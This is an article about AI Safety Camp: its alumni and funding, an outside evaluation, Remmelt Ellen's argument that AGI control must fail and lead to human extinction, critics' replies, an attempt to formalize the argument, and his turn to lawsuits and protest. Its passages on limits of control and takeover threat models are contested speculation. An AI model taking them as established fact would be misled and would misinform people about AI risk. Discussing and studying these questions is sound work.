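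In its appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp said its alumni had held 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organizations. Six alumni were working at Apollo Research in early 2024, including two of its founders. The organizers count only the jobs they know about, so the true number is probably higher. They include jobs at OpenAI, although they consider such jobs harmful on balance.

They also reported that projects begun at the camp had gone on to receive $1.4 million in grants, up from $613,000 a year earlier. About two thirds of the $1.4 million went to two projects, so the total is poor evidence of how much a typical team receives. The policy project that became the AI Standards Lab received $594,000, and the work on AGI being inherently unsafe, in which Ellen is involved, received $305,000.

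Alumni comments on the fundraising page are warm and often specific. Bushnaq wrote that without the camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and might never have done so. His AISC6 project continued for two years, first on LTFF grants and then at Apollo. Ariel Gil of the AI Standards Lab estimated that he would have been delayed by a year or more, and JJ Hepburn by 18 months or more. Marcel Mir joined AISC9 straight after a law degree, worked on a tool for disclosing training data under the EU's AI Act, and was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology. The people who answer a fundraising appeal are those most likely to be grateful. Several of them also describe getting into the field sooner, which is worth less than bringing in someone who would otherwise never have entered it.

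The organizers had commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to look into this through alumni surveys and interviews. Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher. Kwa objected that the camp had commissioned the work, and that a count of researchers is not very informative when a few people produce most of the valuable research. Linsefors agreed that the second point mattered. She said she had asked Arb to write a second report, based on interviews with the most successful alumni about how much the camp had contributed to their success.

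Arb also had close ties to the camp. AI Safety Camp lists it among the organizations that grew out of camp conversations and counts two of Arb's founders as alumni. Ellen acknowledged that one founder, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early editions. Another, Gavin Leech, had stepped back from the evaluation and put Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge. Ellen still advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt."

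An independent evaluation would still have faced the main problem, which is working out how many alumni would have entered AI safety without the camp. Surveys and interviews can establish what alumni do now and what they believe the camp did for them, but people who apply are already interested in the field, and some would have found another way in. If half of the researchers Arb counted as new would have entered the field anyway, each additional one would have cost twice as much, or $24,000 to $60,000. That might still be cheap. One participant in the 2021–22 edition guessed that MATS cost about 50 times as much as the camp, and thought the camp worth funding even though MATS had more impact. He had not researched the figure, but MATS did operate on a larger scale. The LTFF's April 2023 report lists a single grant of $316,000 to MATS, more than the fund gave the camp in all four of its grants.

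A better test would follow the applicants the camp turned down, especially those who narrowly missed a place. AISC10 invited fewer than half of its team applicants, so there are plenty of people to compare, though leads presumably picked those most likely to succeed even without the camp.

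## Remmelt Ellen's case against building AGI, and its place in the camp

Ellen came to oppose AGI after years of promoting effective altruism (EA). He began organizing for the movement in 2015. In a 2023 comment on Manifund, he wrote that he had never imagined becoming so critical of the community he was building up. His 2017 posts on the EA Forum, where he writes as Remmelt, are about growing a network in the Netherlands. By March 2021 he was writing about "blindspots" in EA and the rationalist community.

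He turned to AGI itself in December 2022, two months after AISC7 had hosted a project on Landry's argument. On 19 December he argued that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety. He published three lists on Christmas Eve. The first was on why stopping the development of AGI is "hard but doable". He had compiled it for a friend in technical AI safety who didn't expect AI progress to stop, drawing on an essay by Matthijs Maas about technologies that had once seemed inevitable but that people delayed or gave up. In June 2023 Ellen published his main essay on the subject, *The Control Problem*.

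In a note on his forum profile, Remmelt wrote that he was no longer part of EA because of its "overreaches". The note was there by the end of March 2025 but is undated, so he may have left earlier. In a longer version, he objected that EA's leading members ran technocratic projects that could go ruinously wrong, that its philosophy put influencing outcomes ahead of letting people choose together, and that its culture promoted both without listening properly to anyone else.

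### From uncontrolled effects to extinction

Ellen credits Landry, whom he calls his mentor, with all the technical reasoning in the essay, and describes his own part as translation. He defines AGI unusually, as machinery that learns across many domains and also makes and maintains its own parts without human help. A fully automated economy would qualify, but GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, did not. He calls such machinery "safe" if someone can guarantee an upper limit on the chance that it kills all humans over decades to centuries.

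Ellen argues that any method of controlling AGI has to work as a loop. Sensors detect what is happening, and the system models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with the values it is supposed to respect, and acts to correct the difference. He says something gets lost at every stage. Sensors miss faint or distant effects, models are simpler than the world, small errors grow in chaotic systems, and corrections arrive late. He concludes that AGI will always have some effects that its controller misses.

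Evolution then acts on those effects. Parts wear out and need replacing, and the machinery keeps changing as it learns new code and builds new hardware. If a part's side effects help bring about more parts like it, that kind of part becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the material the machinery is made of. Unlike the better-known worry that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources as a means to it, this argument doesn't require the machinery to have a goal. Ellen thinks error correction makes the problem worse, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread.

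The conditions that suit hardware are mostly bad for people. Making chips requires heating silicon above 1,400 °C, and the finished chips run best in the cold. Human bodies need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives. Ellen expects the machinery to push the environment towards the conditions it needs until humans can't survive. He reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years, partly because machines can copy code almost instantly and replace hardware in days or months.

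Ellen distinguishes between two conclusions. One is that nobody can guarantee a low risk of extinction, which he considers reason enough never to build AGI. The other, much stronger, is that extinction becomes certain if AGI persists long enough.

In January 2025 he gave a shorter argument for the claim about control. More intelligence takes more components, he argued, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. For example, a machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950. Larger groups of parts and things outside the machine add further possible interactions.

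But growth in the number of interactions doesn't prove that control fails. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules, because it only needs to measure an average. Engineers also limit which parts can affect each other, and many interactions cancel out or do no harm. A controller could miss nearly all of the 4,950 pairs and still keep people alive if it could measure and correct the conditions people depend on. Ellen anticipates part of this reply, granting that temperature and pressure can be controlled locally, but he thinks the machinery would need innumerable other conditions that no controller could cover. He would still have to show that some of these are lethal, that selection favours them, and that nobody would notice and reverse them in time.

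### Critics and replies

A LessWrong reader made the most patient criticism in the comments on *The Control Problem*. The reader valued the ecological way of thinking but thought Ellen had described a plausible scenario and called it a logical necessity. The reader argued that machines could instead leave for the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life, and that although evolution has not given AI the restraint it gave human children, alignment research aims to supply such traits by design.

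Ellen answered that a population of components doesn't decide anything, so expecting it to leave Earth is like expecting an invasive species to leave Australia. Some of the machinery might leave, he said, but the rest would be enough to end human civilization. He agreed that engineers would aim to supply traits by design, but asked whether they could build in constraints that would still hold after the machinery began to modify itself. Alignment researchers regard that question as open too, so the two were closer on this point than the tone of the exchange suggests. When the reader said that the argument showed at best a practical difficulty, Ellen replied that this would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. His policy therefore doesn't depend on the impossibility claim, which has damaged his credibility more than any other part of his case.

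Ellen restated the problem in October 2025 in *Designing for perpetual control*, arguing that the longer people want AGI to stay safe, the more they are asking for control that never fails. A commenter objected that the same logic applies to humanity, which is also a learning system that has to control itself indefinitely. Ellen's account of substrates does distinguish humans from AGI, since humans share their basic needs with the life around them. But the objection shows that his case depends much more on this difference than on the general limits of control.

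Bushnaq had argued with Ellen and Landry during AISC6, in comments on a shared document. According to Ellen, Bushnaq believed that a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could act on. Ellen answered that the possible effects will always outnumber those that a control system can detect, model and correct. That may be true, but Bushnaq's position only requires control over the effects that could build up to something lethal. Bushnaq wrote that he had found Landry's arguments entirely unconvincing, could not get across why, and gave up when the discussion became draining. He still liked and respected Ellen, but thought he was wrong on this technical matter in a way that fits what people imagine when they hear the word "crank". Ellen replied that Bushnaq had used the word without giving an argument, and that people may be unconvinced simply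 because they haven't understood.

Quintin Pope, another critic from that period, also failed to change Ellen's mind. Ellen said Pope's counterarguments assumed that AGI would be a set of internal agents that someone could keep track of, and he thought that assumption was shaky. Pope might well summarize his arguments differently.

After Ellen shared a text by Landry, Paul Christiano, who had funded a team from the first camp, wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen called this somewhat hyperbolic. He replied that anyone making such a serious accusation should avoid vague statements of their own, and that calling an essay with short lines a "poem" did not refute anything in it. Christiano's remark is strong evidence of how the text reads to an expert, but much weaker evidence about any particular step of the argument.

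### The attempt to prove it

Ellen has denied claiming to have a mathematical proof. Landry had worked out his reasoning in his own analytical notation and in computer programs, which other researchers couldn't readily check. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Ellen therefore proposed an AISC10 project to put part of it into ordinary mathematics. His most prominent collaborator was Anders Sandberg. SFF paid for the work, adding $135,000 to its earlier grant of $170,000.

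Sandberg's version is a toy model that represents both the AGI and the system meant to align it as functions on strings of bits. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they scramble their input. In a very hashy function, changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. The researchers wanted to know when the alignment system can no longer keep the AGI's output within a desired range.

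A theorem like this would apply to real machines only if they scramble information in a similar way, and engineers usually try to build things so that small changes have small effects. Ellen said the model was meant to work under conservative assumptions about this. One critic who read the proposal expected the team to prove something close to Rice's theorem, an established result that no general procedure can predict every program's behaviour. Ellen agreed that such theorems only establish some limits to control and said he wanted a stronger result. Even full success would have shown only that AGI can't be contained. He left for later the argument that AGI converges on extinction.

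He also asked applicants to wait to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted that he couldn't give them good evidence in advance that it was worth their time. The request is honest, but it tends to select a team that already trusts the conclusion.

Ellen promised at least one draft paper by April 2025. The summary in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), for a team that included Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu, describes something much more modest, a "first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter and how fast the cost of control grows with them. It was still unclear whether that growth is linear, exponential or abrupt, which matters because control might be feasible if its cost grows linearly.

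In June 2025 Ellen, Veron and Orpheus Lummis organized a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville, with Sandberg, Landry and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy among the participants. The program in *Limits to Control Workshop* includes a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", and lists the paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming. The paper does not appear to have come out since. A month after the meeting, when Ellen defined *Limits to Control* as a research field, he still described impossibility theorems as something the field aims to discover.

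### Lawsuits, protests and criticism of AI safety

In September 2023, Ellen argued on the EA Forum that many communities already wanted to restrict AI companies for their own reasons. Artists object to companies training models on their work without consent, workers to shoddy automation, and environmentalists to the power and water that data centres use. He wanted AI safety funders to help pay for these groups' legal cases, and had asked for money on Manifund to prepare some, including a European case over the data used to train AI. He reasoned that lawsuits are an ordinary part of business and deal with concrete harms that are already illegal, so nobody has to agree about the risk of extinction first.

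Some EA Forum readers doubted that this would reduce the risk. One pointed out that an AI running on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one running on coal, and Ellen agreed. Another feared that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the companies. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had only helped the companies grow. A supporter of a global moratorium thought the courts were too slow, and added that artists might be satisfied with royalties, which would leave the larger danger unaddressed. Ellen answered that artists want to be asked for consent as well as paid, and that a worldwide agreement would take even longer. The possibility of royalties is still a weakness in the strategy, because a company that can afford to settle can carry on training. A potential donor on Manifund told Ellen they would much rather fund him to do something like lead a protest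 march.

Remmelt took up protest. In October 2024 he published an explanation of why the group Stop AI was barricading OpenAI, which EA Forum readers voted down to a negative score. The camp's fundraising page for AISC11 lists Stop AI among the communities he works with. For the camp itself, he had said he wanted direct action that exposes mass violations of civil rights and offers legal means of restricting AI companies. In December 2025 he posted on LessWrong about a journalist's investigation in *The Atlantic* of a core organizer who broke his commitment to nonviolence and left Stop AI.

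Ellen aims much of his criticism at AI safety itself. In *The Control Problem* he listed Tallinn's early funding of DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and FTX's $500 million for Anthropic as cases in which people worried about AGI had financed the companies building it. Tallinn also pays for most SFF grants, so Ellen was probably criticizing one of his own backers. In February 2024 he argued that technical safety research at these companies does more harm than good. He thinks it gives the public an impression of safety, and that some alignment techniques have mainly made products easier to sell. The LessWrong community has resisted his ideas about control, but his September 2025 post calling Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists" was well received there.

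The camp's organizers adopted part of this position. In an update to the AISC10 appeal, Ellen and Linsefors said they now considered jobs at OpenAI "net negative" and were seriously concerned about jobs at other AGI companies. AI Safety Camp repeated this in the appeal for AISC11, directly below a list of alumni jobs, including some at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ellen told a donor there that alumni going to OpenAI and DeepMind would be a reason not to give to the camp.

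More recently he has looked for allies in finance and on the American right. He has called a collapse of the AI market the best chance of restricting AI, and in May 2025 he and Marcus Abramovitch announced a bet on whether one would happen. That September he reported that speakers at NatCon, a conservative conference, were mostly against AI. In March 2026 he asked readers whether they would pause even if the "bad guys" don't, and in April he shared a *New Yorker* article that raised questions about whether OpenAI's leaders can be trusted.

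### Two streams in one camp

For AISC9, Ellen took responsibility for projects to restrict AI development and Linsefors for all the others, and neither needed the other's approval. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors told people with ideas for stopping or pausing AI to contact Ellen.

Four of the 29 projects opened for AISC9 were in Ellen's stream. AI Safety Camp reported turning down a third of the proposals in his stream and a fifth of those in hers. Since he accepted four, heRejected only about two, too few to show that he was stricter. The organizers also admitted that, as volunteers that year, they had settled for less careful selection than they wanted.

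Linsefors wrote in January 2024 that alignment was probably technically possible, though she wasn't sure, and that she was still trying to understand exactly why Ellen thought otherwise. She expected researchers to need more time even if it was possible, so she welcomed projects that might slow AI down without serious side effects. A year later she said that Ellen had not yet accepted any project she would have rejected.

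Habryka, who had refused to fund the camp largely because of Ellen, thought Ellen was also putting off potential participants. He said he had heard at least three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join for that reason. Linsefors said she would be surprised if this had a significant effect. Team applications for AISC10 had just risen by 65%, so Ellen was not scaring off newcomers in general, but Habryka was talking about people who already knew the field.

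The projects are mostly more conventional than Ellen's theory. One of the four from AISC9 studied campaigns to send messages to members of Congress. At AISC10, a team developed a course for policymakers, lawyers and researchers on legal liability for AI systems in high-stakes sectors. Another made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, talking to thousands of people. The original plan, in *AI Safety Camp 10*, was to make video ads in which construction workers, fast food employees and others said why AI must be stopped, with a link to a regular call where viewers could sign up to protest or donate. The published summary doesn't give the number of people who joined such a call.

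The organizers had hoped to expand Ellen's stream from four projects to 15 for AISC10 if they found the money, but it reached only about five. By AISC11, its share of the camp's projects had risen to about one in three, from one in seven at AISC9. Two donors gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 that AI Safety Camp reported for its matched fundraiser, and they earmarked it for Stop/Pause projects.

AI Safety Camp plans to use AISC12 to help start projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development". Erik Leklem, who donated to the AISC12 appeal, was on an AISC11 team led by Ananthi Al Ramiah that studied how to design mass movements for safe AI. He wrote that the camp had helped push him to leave a US government career in national security and work on AI safety full time.
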